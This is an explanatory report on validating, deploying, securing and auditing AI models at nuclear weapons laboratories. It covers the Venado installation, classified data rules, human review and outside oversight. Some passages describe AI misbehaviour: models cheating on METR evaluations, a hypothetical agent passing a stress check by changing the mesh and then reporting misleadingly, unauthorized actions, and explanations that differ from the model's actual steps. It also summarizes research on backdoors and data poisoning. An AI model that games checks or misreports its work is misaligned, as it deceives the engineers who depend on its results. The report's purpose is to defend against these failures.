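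Sandia uses rockets to test under harsher conditions. In a test called Atrax, a sounding rocket, which makes a short flight into space and back, carried instruments through re-entry. According to Sandia Lab News, aerodynamic forces and the structure's response interact during re-entry in ways that are difficult to replicate on the ground. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* reports that engineers are using the data to check their simulations for the W93 warhead. A flight like that would be a much harder test of the Aires Tide design than a balloon drop.

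### When the model can affect its own test

Independent checks lose their value if the model can influence them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust, and a buyer who saw only the high one would badly misjudge the model.

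Cheating on an engineering task might look ordinary. Suppose an agent's task is to alter the thin-ribbed bracket until the highest stress is below 145 megapascals. The full code gave 147.5 on a mesh of 1 mm elements and 140 on a mesh of 4 mm elements, so an agent that is free to change the mesh can meet the target without changing the bracket. The agent's report would truthfully give a stress of 140, and only someone who compared the mesh settings would notice the switch.

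Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory faced a milder version of this problem when they used Google's AlphaEvolve to speed up scientific software. AlphaEvolve generates many variations of a program and keeps those that score best. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that some optimization work that could take months or years took days. His team found that it had to define the goal carefully and make the scoring emphasize correctness. It also encouraged less precise numbers where the calculation allowed it. If the score had rewarded speed alone, the search could have kept the fastest program even if its answers were no longer accurate enough.

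Some AI models in 2026 also took actions their operators had not authorized, so written instructions are not enough to protect a test. The person who owns the requirement should set the mesh, the loads and the limit in files the agent can read but not change. Someone else should rerun the final design from a separate account and include a few test cases the agent has never seen. The laboratory should save every attempt and count a tampered check as a failure. It should also report the number of tampered checks separately, because a model that passes 90 tests and tampers with ten would otherwise get the same score as one that passes 90 and fails ten without tampering.

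### Whether human reviewers catch errors

The 2023 strategy's interim rule allows a person in the loop in place of a validated solution, which assumes that the person will notice when the AI is wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when it was contradicted by other instruments they knew to be reliable.

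Experts also defer to wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Unlike the radiologists, an engineer can often calculate the answer herself, but this helps only if she does the calculation, preferably before she sees the AI's figure.

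Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of target objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As AI tools improve, their errors will become rarer, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

The volume of material makes this worse. Hernandez told MeriTalk that AI can generate so much that "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it". At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than four working weeks to read the 35,000 lines of the translated climate model, and about three years to read a typical weapons code of 1.3 million lines.

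A laboratory can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers find them. Airports already test screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. For engineering reviews, someone outside the review team would insert known faults into AI-generated work, such as pounds read as newtons, a deleted hole, swapped material properties, or a citation to a report that doesn't support the claim. Reviewers should know that the laboratory does this, but not when or where. The person who plants the errors keeps a list of them and removes them all before anyone uses the work.

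Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors. Their catch rate is 75%, but with only 40 errors the true rate could plausibly be from 59% to 87%. If they also found 12 real errors in the same work, the best estimate is that it contained 12 / 0.75 = 16, so four remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Planted errors that are too obvious would inflate the catch rate, so it is best to copy mistakes that the tool has actually made.

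The number of false alarms also matters, because a reviewer who rejects every document catches every error. So does the frequency of planted errors. If half of all documents contain one, reviewers will be more alert than in ordinary work, and Wolfe's result suggests that the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting errors in 2% of documents is more realistic, but getting 40 errors then takes 2,000 documents. A small team could spread the documents over a year or more and accept a rough estimate.

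Once reviewers' catch rate has been measured, a manager can include human review in the same calculation as other safeguards. If 8% of an AI tool's drafts contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 75% of them, about 2% of the drafts still go out with a serious error. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would cut that to 0.5% if the two worked independently. The improvement will be smaller if the second reviewer sees the first's signature before starting, or if both rely on the same AI-written explanation. In those cases, the laboratory should measure the pair's combined catch rate.

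## Installing and running a model on a classified network

An AI tool that summarizes classified test reports must run on a classified network, and a federal official must first accept the risk of running it there. The official considers secrecy and sabotage, not accuracy, so an approved model can still give the wrong value for a mechanical stress.

### Restricted Data and need-to-know

Information about nuclear weapons is classified from the start, whereas most other government secrets are classified only when an official decides that releasing them would do harm. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data stay classified until the government declassifies them or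 moves them to another category.

The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for machine-written text. If a language model on a laboratory's network combines public physics into a new idea for a weapon part, the idea is Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it. The Act's reach over private citizens is less settled. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

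Energy Department Order 475.2 requires staff who write on classified subjects to have a person trained in classification review anything that might be classified. An engineer who writes two reports a month can manage that. If 300 people each ask a model 20 questions a day, it produces 6,000 answers a day, far too many to review. The practical course is to treat every answer as classified at the highest level the network allows, and to review only what someone wants to take off the network.

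Anyone reading Restricted Data needs both a clearance and a work-related reason to see it, called need-to-know. For laboratory staff, Restricted Data at the Secret level normally requires a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest. Order 452.8 sorts especially sensitive weapon data into numbered "Sigma" categories that require further approval. An engineer who works on one component therefore can't browse the files on another, and an AI tool with access to both sets of files has to enforce the same limit.

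### Whether training makes a model secret

The Atomic Energy Act predates modern neural networks and has no specific rule for weights, the numbers set during training. There is still a strong case for treating a model trained on classified data as classified, because models can reproduce text from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers. A model trained on classified reports could reproduce them in the same way, and its weights would then hold Restricted Data in another form, as a compressed file does.

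It is safer to classify a model at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it than to release it if tests recover nothing classified. Most passages may leave no recoverable trace, but the tests would cover only the prompts that the testers thought of, while a foreign government with a copy of the weights could keep trying for years. The rule also applies to surrogates, although they contain no text. A surrogate trained on 400 classified simulations will approximate the result of any of them, and of thousands of cases in between.

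Training a model on a classified report changes its weights, but having the model read the report to answer a question does not. The report may still remain in saved conversations, temporary memory and search indexes, and the laboratory has to protect all of them.

A laboratory has a reason to keep the vendor's weights as delivered and connect them to a search tool, because it can then compare its copy with the vendor's at any time. If it retrains the model on old test records, as the designers' assistant in the 2023 strategy would require, only cleared people can inspect the result. The vendor's engineers would need clearances to investigate any new mistakes.

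### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which covers national security secrets other than Restricted Data, a collection of unclassified items can be classified if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. For example, a company might move a valuable machine in secret. A crane booking gives the date, a parking notice gives the building, and a guard rota shows that only two people are on duty. Each document is harmless on its own, but a search tool that reads all three could answer "When is the machine least protected?" in seconds.

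Many AI tools use retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question. The program should apply the user's permissions before it searches. If it searches everything and relies on the model to leave out what the user may not see, the model's answer could reveal restricted content. Permissions don't stop the tool from combining documents that the user may see individually but that can reveal classified information together, such as a document about a crane, a parking notice and a guard rota. To prevent that, a classification official has to decide in advance which collections the tool may search together.

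Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret number. Suppose a contractor is allowed to ask a tool whether a bracket passes inspection but not to know the stress limit, which lies somewhere between 0 and 512 megapascals. He submits a bracket with a stress of 256. If it passes, the limit is at least 256, and he tries 384 next. Each answer halves the range, so nine questions give him the limit to within one megapascal. The laboratory could limit the number of questions, or look for a user whose questions close in on one value.

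### How a model reached Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory opened Venado, a supercomputer built for AI, in 2024. On 30 January 2025 it announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft and had not yet decided whether to use o1 or another model in the same series.

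According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives arrived in May with armed security, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August. The laboratory's report came about seven months after the announcement, which roughly fits the NNSA administrator's account that an industry team spent most of a year on the work.

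Los Alamos described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Moving Venado to the classified network also cut off a number of research projects that had been using it. When Vox reported this in April 2026, the Mission and Vision supercomputers were due that summer, but in July NNSA scheduled their full deployment for 2027 and 2028.

The laboratory has other barriers inside its network. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, showed Vox's reporter a tape library holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. Which files the model can reach depends on what staff have connected to it, so an approving official should ask for a list of those connections. Outsiders can't see which checks Los Alamos made, but they can work out from the public rules and the threats what an official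 should ask for at each step.

### Licence and transfer

The licence should state the exact version, the permitted uses, whether the laboratory may retrain the model, how long it may keep a copy, and who repairs faults. These terms affect assurance. For example, if the laboratory may not keep an old version, nobody can later repeat a calculation that used it.

During transfer, a model could be stolen, which would mostly harm the vendor, or tampered with, which would mostly harm the laboratory. Locked briefcases and guards protect against both. The standard way to detect tampering is to check each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint. If the vendor sends the fingerprints by a separate route, someone who swapped the files would have to alter the fingerprints too. The laboratory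 should also have a signed record of everyone who held the files.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the laboratory received what the vendor sent. An intruder may have altered the weights earlier, on the vendor's computers. CSIS warns that AI companies and laboratories often train models and prepare data in less restricted places than the classified network, and that attackers have more reason to target those places as the laboratories become harder to break into. It cites Silk Typhoon, a China-linked group that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts.

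### Inspecting the files and software

A model arrives as weights plus the software that runs them. Some weight files can carry hidden commands. Files in the pickle format, long common in Python programs, can run code as soon as someone opens them. A laboratory can require a format that holds only numbers and their labels, ask for a list of every software component, and build the programs from source code instead of accepting prebuilt ones. Staff should first open everything on a spare machine that holds no classified information.

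Poisoned training data are much harder to find. Frontier models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where an attacker can publish pages designed to teach a model a hidden response. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 such documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which a user would at least notice.

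A model might also change its behaviour in response to a detail in its prompt, such as the date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that any commercial model has such a fault.

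Ordinary testing offers little protection here, because an attacker would choose a trigger that the tests leave out. Testers can vary dates, project names and file headings to see whether the answers change, but they can't try everything. Independent checks of each output are more dependable. If the model put an error in the heat calculation for the rod, comparing the result with a reference solution could expose it whatever the trigger was. Checking temperatures would not catch code that also copies files it shouldn't read, so generated code should run with access to as few files as possible.

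Choosing the vendor carefully removes part of the threat. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, collected the views of 15 experts from national laboratories for NNSA's international nuclear security office. One warned against language models "trained by a potentially hostile country or organization". Using an American vendor addresses that concern, but the vendor can still collect poisoned pages from the web.

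NNSA already has a programme against sabotage of weapons and the systems that make them. In a public summary of its ten-year cyber assurance strategy, NNSA commits to checking integrity from initial design to retirement. The summary covers the physical systems used to design, build and test components, and the information technology inside weapons. It doesn't mention AI, and a language model that drafts design code doesn't clearly belong to either group, although a fault in its code could affect a component.

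### Installing on an isolated machine

Classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. The threat at installation is an unexpected connection, perhaps from a program that tries to send usage statistics to its maker or fetch an update. Staff can run the whole system on a test network, record every attempt to reach an outside address, and remove whatever causes it.

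An air gap is strong but imperfect protection, because people still carry files and equipment across it. Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It probably got in on a USB drive.

Installation can also change a model by accident. The laboratory may use different chips from the vendor, or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Before the transfer, the vendor should record the model's answers to a few hundred questions with the randomness turned off. Laboratory staff then ask the installed copy the same questions. Small differences in wording are normal, but if the score on a set of stress problems falls from 92% to 85%, the installation has damaged the model.

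### Authorization to operate

An authorization to operate is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. Order 205.1 sets the Energy Department's cybersecurity rules. The general method is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework*, under which agencies classify a system by the harm a breach would cause, choose and apply safeguards, and test them before an official accepts the risk.

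The official receives a security plan, an assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Only a government employee can sign to accept the risk on the government's behalf. Contractors run the weapons laboratories, so a laboratory's director can't sign.

At this step, the official could accept a risk nobody described. A plan that lists "one language model" could mean either a chat window that only answers questions or an agent that can start simulations and change files. The plan should list the tools the model can use, the data it can reach and the actions that need a person's approval. If any of these change, the assessor should review the system again.

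On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud environment to receive enterprise authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. Such an authorization generally lets several sites rely on one assessment of the shared computers. The cloud will host NNSA's first Genesis Mission workloads, and NNSA wants to use it to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites while keeping boundaries between them.

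Sharing one system is a sensible saving, but a fault in it could affect every site at once. Connecting more data also increases the danger that a search tool will combine harmless facts into sensitive information. NNSA did not say in its announcement how the cloud is isolated or which AI models it will run. Any model a site adds would still need its own checks, because the cloud's authorization covers the machines the model runs on and not the model.

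### Controlling who may ask what

Once the model is running, the main threat is information leaking between users. This can happen if the system saves one person's question and shows part of it to another, if the search tool ignores permissions, or if the laboratory has trained the model on files that only some users may see.

Training a model on project documents causes the most trouble, because every user gets the same weights. A laboratory with eight projects could train eight models, but people who work on two projects might need a model trained on both, and there are 28 possible pairs. Retrieving documents with each user's own permissions avoids this. The laboratory could still train a shared model on documents that every user may read.

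Staff can test the separation between projects by planting false documents. They put a report on an invented bracket, with a load limit of 47.3 kilonewtons, in project A's files. Then they log in as a project B user and try to get the number by asking for it directly, asking for a summary of all brackets, or asking the model to repeat earlier conversations. If the number appears, the separation has failed. If 299 varied attempts find nothing, the leak rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%, though a determined insider would try other kinds.

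Instructions to the model, such as "do not discuss project A with this user", are a weak safeguard because clever prompts can get round them. The program that fetches the files should enforce the limits on access.

Weapons sites still make ordinary security mistakes. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026) reports that NNSA proposed a $196,350 penalty in October 2026 for mishandling classified information at the Special Technologies Laboratory, which develops measurement technology for the weapons programme. One of the four findings received the highest severity rating. Officials have not identified the information or confirmed whether anyone saw it without authorization, and the operator can contest the findings. The laboratory also works on combining AI with sensors, but the newspaper does not link the violations to AI. An official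 weighing a new AI tool should ask how well the site already protects its ordinary files, because the tool will inherit any incorrect permissions.

### Updates and frozen versions

Laboratories freeze a model at one version because the evidence gathered for that version may not hold for the next, and because an engineer who wants to repeat last year's calculation needs last year's model. Freezing also prevents a vendor's changes from suddenly altering the model.

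The drawback is that faults remain until the laboratory installs an update, which carries the same threats as the first transfer. The laboratory therefore has to check the fingerprints, inspect the files, compare the reference answers and find out what the vendor changed. OpenAI published system cards for two successive generations 75 days apart in 2026. At that pace, a laboratory that took seven months over each installation would finish almost three generations behind. Later installations should go faster than Venado's, because much of that work was new and it included moving a whole supercomputer.

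The laboratory can save time by deciding in advance how much testing each kind of change needs. A new screening rule or a corrected instruction doesn't change the weights, so a short set of tests may be enough. New weights require the full comparison, in which staff run the old and new versions side by side on the laboratory's own problems until they understand the differences. If a known fault needs immediate action, staff can switch off the affected use instead of the whole model.

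NNSA's plans may make it harder to freeze models. In December 2025, it asked AI companies, cloud providers, universities and others for ideas on developing and running AI on classified systems, preparing training data, and forming partnerships (NNSA 2025). One aim was "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". A model that keeps learning from new simulations becomes a new version after every round of training. An official could authorize the training procedure and limit how much the scores may change, but each version used for a serious decision would need to be saved and tested separately.

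### Removal, and the 2026 dispute with Anthropic

A laboratory may have to remove a model because the vendor stops supporting it, someone finds a serious fault, or the government has a dispute with the vendor. Staff then have to find every copy of the weights, search indexes, saved conversations and any retrained versions. They must destroy some of these and may need to keep others in locked storage so that auditors can repeat old results. The licence should allow the laboratory to keep them for this purpose.

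A model is harder to remove once staff depend on it. Grider told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." A laboratory should therefore test a substitute before it needs one and check that staff can still do the most important work without either model.

A model may have to be removed suddenly, as the dispute between the US government and Anthropic shows. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026).

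The order reached the weapons laboratories, at least on their unclassified side. FedScoop had reported that Anthropic was offering its enterprise chatbot to all Lawrence Livermore staff, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore among the places where Claude was available. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*, that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". It is not clear from outside what the review concluded or how much work Livermore's staff had to redo.

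Venado was less exposed to the dispute because it ran OpenAI's model. There is no public sign that the dispute interrupted classified simulation work, but the laboratories do some work for the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. A project paid for by the Pentagon might therefore face limits that an NNSA project does not. The Justice Department argued in court that Anthropic's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" (Bloomberg, *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban*, 2026). Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the designation in September (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

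Officials usually apply that label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, but the Pentagon's stated objection in March was to restrictions on lawful use. Anyone deciding whether to approve a model should find out why a company was labeled, since a dispute over terms and a suspicion of altered weights call for different responses. Suspicion about the weights would cast doubt on past results as well as future ones.

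The military's experience suggests that removing a model takes time. Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that US forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran after the designation took effect. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told them that removing it would be "painful for all involved".

### The same steps with a commercial cloud model

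A company that uses a model through a commercial cloud never handles the weights, so the vendor or the cloud host takes most of these steps.

| Step | Main threat | Evidence a weapons laboratory should want | Usual commercial cloud practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and transfer | Stolen or altered weights; terms that forbid the intended use | A licence naming the version and uses, fingerprints sent separately, a record of who held the files | The customer accepts the vendor's terms and receives no weights |
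| Inspection | Hidden code; poisoned training data | A list of software components, scans, tests for triggers, independent checks of the model's products | The customer relies on the vendor's tests and security certificates |
| Installation | Unexpected outside connections; accidental changes to the model | A record of attempted connections, reference answers that match the vendor's | The customer connects its software to the vendor's service |
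| Authorization | An official accepts a risk that nobody described | A security plan covering tools and data, an assessor's report, a list of open weaknesses | A company's security team approves the purchase; federal agencies also use FedRAMP |
| Control of users | One user sees another's secrets | Planted documents, permissions applied before each search | The host separates customers; each customer sets permissions for its own staff |
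| Updates | New faults or tampering; old faults left in place | A repeat of the transfer checks and side-by-side tests | The vendor updates the service; customers can sometimes keep an old version for a time |
| Removal | Forgotten copies; dependence on one vendor | A list of copies, destruction records, a tested substitute | The customer closes the account, and the vendor deletes data as the contract requires |

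Laboratories use both arrangements. Sandia has offered staff a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions since May 2024, and says it was the first site in the weapons complex to do so (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). Users have to judge whether a question is classified before they type it, which can be difficult. For example, "Why would this alloy crack after 30 years?" might reveal which alloy a weapon contains and what worries the laboratory about it.

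### What isolation costs and what it protects

Running a model on a classified network makes it harder to find out whether it is reliable. The model goes out of date, fixes arrive late, and the vendor can't monitor it for misbehaviour. Only cleared people with a need to know can test it, and such a small group will take far longer to find a rare fault than a large number of public users would.

Running the model on a classified network keeps the laboratory's secrets away from the vendor and from anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems. Outsiders also have far fewer ways to give the model instructions, and nobody can change it or switch it off remotely. These protections matter more than the drawbacks when the model handles Restricted Data, because no one can take back a secret that has reached another government, whereas an independent check can still catch a wrong stress value before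 anyone builds the part. For generic engineering questions, a current model in an approved cloud may be both safer to rely on and easier to check.

A laboratory could regain some of the outside scrutiny it loses on a classified network by keeping a second copy of the model on an unclassified machine, if the licence allows it. Outside experts could try to make that copy fail on unclassified problems, such as those about brackets and heated rods, and the vendor could study any faults they found. The results would apply to the classified copy as long as both had the same weights, settings and software. This testing would miss faults that appear only with classified documents.

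Los Alamos had something close to this for a short time in 2025, when scientists used o3 on Venado for open research before the machine moved to a classified network. It isn't public whether anyone recorded the faults they found. Vision, one of the two new supercomputers, may offer another chance, because Vox reported that one of the pair is meant for less sensitive science.

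## Records, independent review and audit

A part may remain in a weapon after the engineer who approved it has left the laboratory. Anyone who questions the part 20 years later will have to work from her records. For a conventional simulation, she would keep the code, input file and results. For an AI-assisted result, she also needs to record the model used, its training data, what she asked it and the reasons for trusting its answer.

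### A record for one result

This invented record returns to the supplier's batch of thin-ribbed brackets. The engineer set aside the surrogate's answer of 146 megapascals and had a language-model agent write the input file for a run of the full code. The run gave 148 megapascals for a 50 kg instrument, too close to the limit of 150 to accept. Because stress is proportional to load here, a 40 kg instrument would reduce the stress to 118. She proposed accepting the batch for instruments of up to 40 kg.

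| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the batch hold a 40 kg instrument with the highest stress below 150 megapascals? |
| Answer | 118 megapascals, uncertainty 12, so a margin of 32 and a QMU ratio of 2.7 against a minimum of 2 |
| Models | Language model: name, version and fingerprint of the weight files. Physics code: version. Surrogate: version, with a note that nobody relied on its answer |
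| Training data | Surrogate: the 400 runs and where they are. Language model: the vendor's short description, since the laboratory has nothing else |
| Settings | Randomness off, reasoning setting, tools the agent could use, chips and supporting software |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, the engineer's requests, the documents the agent read, and all three of its attempts |
| Code | The input file and meshing script exactly as run, with the engineer's corrections marked |
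| Checks | Three mesh sizes; a second input file that a colleague built from the drawing; load tests on three brackets |
| Reviewer | Name, what he examined, how long he took, what he asked her to change |
| Reason for acceptance | The load tests came within 4% of the simulation, and the ratio is above the minimum |
| Limits | This batch only, 40 kg, indoors. Reopen if anyone finds a fault in the physics code or the language model |

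Software can collect most of these entries, but a person has to write the reason for acceptance. "Reviewed and approved" is useless to a later reader, but she could see from the reason in the table that she should look at the load tests first.

The model can usually explain its own work. The laboratory can save that explanation but shouldn't accept a result because of it, since the steps a model describes can differ from the steps it took. A separate program should log each action as the agent takes it, in files the agent can't change.

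Failed attempts also belong in the record. In this example, the agent's first two input files were wrong and the third was right. If the engineer had kept only the third, a manager calculating the agent's success rate would have counted one success in one attempt instead of one in three.

### When the vendor withdraws the model

If the vendor stops licensing the language model five years later and the laboratory has to delete its copy, a checker can still run the saved input file on the physics code, compare it with the drawing and put another bracket under load. None of these checks requires the language model, so she can confirm or refute the result as before.

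Without a working copy of the model, an analyst can't ask it to write a file again, find out whether two failures in three attempts were typical, or test whether a differently worded request would have produced a different mesh. This becomes a problem when someone finds a fault late. If another site discovers that the model sometimes read pounds as newtons, a laboratory with a working copy can rerun its old prompts and measure how often that happened. Without one, staff have to check the saved files by hand.

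Losing access to a model is worse when its answer is itself the product. Say a laboratory asks a model to pick out which of 2,000 old inspection reports mention a crack, and gets 40. Anyone can reread the 40, but once the model is gone nobody can probe how it treated the other 1,960. Staff could read 299 of those at random, and if none mentioned a crack, the zero-failure formula would put the missed share below about 1%, or some 20 reports. It would be better to read the sample before anyone uses the list, and to file the whole list with the record.

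Keeping a model's weights costs little, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one modern storage tape. Running the model again in 20 years is harder, because the chips and supporting software will have changed. A laboratory that wants to be able to do so has to preserve the software along with the weights and periodically rerun the old reference questions. A company that used the same model through a commercial cloud would have only its own logs.

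### Review inside the weapons programme

A colleague provides the first outside check on a result. Energy Department Order 414.1 sets the quality-assurance rules for the department's contractors, and NNSA adds its own policy for weapon parts. The order requires people who did not do the work to verify a design before it is approved. It was not written with AI agents in mind, so who "did the work" is debatable when a model wrote the input file. The safest reading is that both the engineer and the model did. Under that reading, a colleague can verify the design by building a second input file from the drawing, but not by rerunning the same agent with the same prompt.

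The next level up is the yearly assessment of the stockpile. In 2025 Congress moved the law on it from section 2525 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6117 of Title 10, so older documents cite the old section. The laboratory heads share the duty with the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, and their reports are due by 1 December. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass the reports to the President "without change" by 1 February, with any comments of their own, and the President must forward them to Congress by 15 March.

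The law has no clause on AI, but it requires each laboratory head to state whether the "science-based tools and methods" behind the assessment are adequate, and to identify anything that harms the laboratory's ability to judge accurately. A head who had relied on an unvalidated surrogate model would find it hard to avoid disclosing that under at least one of these requirements.

Each laboratory head must also set up a challenge team, which the law calls a red team, with experts from both of the other laboratories. The team reviews and challenges the head's assessment, then reports its findings to the head, who summarizes them for the Secretary. This is a weakness because heads summarize criticism of their own work, but well-informed people at the other two laboratories could notice a misleading summary and raise the criticism again.

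The law allows, but does not require, NNSA's administrator to create a "dual validation team" from the laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. The team gets all the surveillance and underground test data for every system in the stockpile, does its own calculations and pursues its own experiments. This is about as independent as a technical review can be within the weapons complex.

AI could erode that independence without anyone intending it. The three laboratories share Venado and the licensed model on it. If a designer at one laboratory uses the model to draft an analysis and a reviewer at another uses it to check that draft, both may accept the same mistake. A red team examining AI-assisted work should use a different model or, preferably, a physics code and an input file that were both prepared without AI. The law doesn't require this, so each team would have to insist on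 it.

Federal supervision of the contractors is thin by comparison. The Congressional Research Service counts about 2,000 NNSA employees at headquarters and in the field offices, a number Congress limits, in a total workforce of 62,465. That is roughly one federal employee for every 30 contractor staff. Few of the 2,000 will be able to judge a neural network, but they can check that a record exists and that the right people signed it.

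Three further bodies can look in from outside:

- **The Energy Department's Inspector General** audits programmes, investigates wrongdoing and can demand records. President Trump dismissed the department's Inspector General in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others, so the office's independence is itself in some doubt.
- **The Government Accountability Office** sends staff to read documents, visit sites and interview officials. It publishes recommendations and tracks whether the agency follows them.
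- **JASON** advises when an agency or Congress asks. Its members include physicists with clearances who don't work for the laboratories.

The published findings on AI from GAO and JASON are general. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) examined a July 2024 plan that lists 46 investments in research facilities over 20 years. NNSA had no plans to update the list, and GAO named AI among the technologies that might make it out of date. In August 2026, NNSA promised to set up regular updates by the end of the year. GAO reviewed buildings and staff, and didn't test whether any AI tool gave right answers. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* (2017), JASON judged deep neural networks immature in reliability, verification and other qualities that engineers expect. Models have improved enormously since, so that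 judgment is out of date, but the qualities JASON listed are still worth checking.

In its 2006 review of QMU, GAO examined laboratory methods closely enough to find two laboratories combining uncertainties in different ways. It could examine the use of AI as closely with the records described above. An auditor would choose 20 accepted results at random and ask for the file on each. If all 20 files were complete, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most 14% of the remaining files had gaps, which is weak assurance but far better than none.

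None of these reviewers can stop a laboratory from using a tool. The laboratory's director, NNSA and the official who signed the authorization to operate each can, though all of them have to deliver warheads on schedule. Congress can cut off funding, but it learns of a problem only if a reviewer's finding reaches it in time.

### Audits of commercial AI developers

Companies that build frontier models had no general duty to hire outside auditors until 2026, when the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to impose one on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028 each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. On 29 September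 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements.

The table sets both beside the optional team in the weapons programme.

| | Dual validation team | Illinois auditor | Outside evaluator under the accord |
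|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | NNSA's administrator | The developer | The developer |
| Question | What condition is this warhead in? | Does the developer follow its own plan and the law? | Do the developer's controls work as intended? |
| Access | All surveillance and underground test data | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Own experiments | Yes | No provision | No provision |
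| Readers | The laboratory concerned, then, in summary, the President and Congress | The public and state officials, after redaction | A committee of the developer's board |
| Power to stop a use | None | None, but the state's Attorney General can sue | None |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors seemingly broad access, but a developer may require them to read everything on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although it can't tie payment to the result and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily pay.

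For a weapons laboratory, the audit's larger limit is what it covers. The Illinois law lists a model giving expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon among its catastrophic risks, so the vendor's auditor will examine how the company prevents such help. A weapons laboratory, however, licenses the model to support lawful work on nuclear weapons. The law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not require the auditor to examine the laboratory's use. The audit also does not cover whether the model computes a stress correctly.

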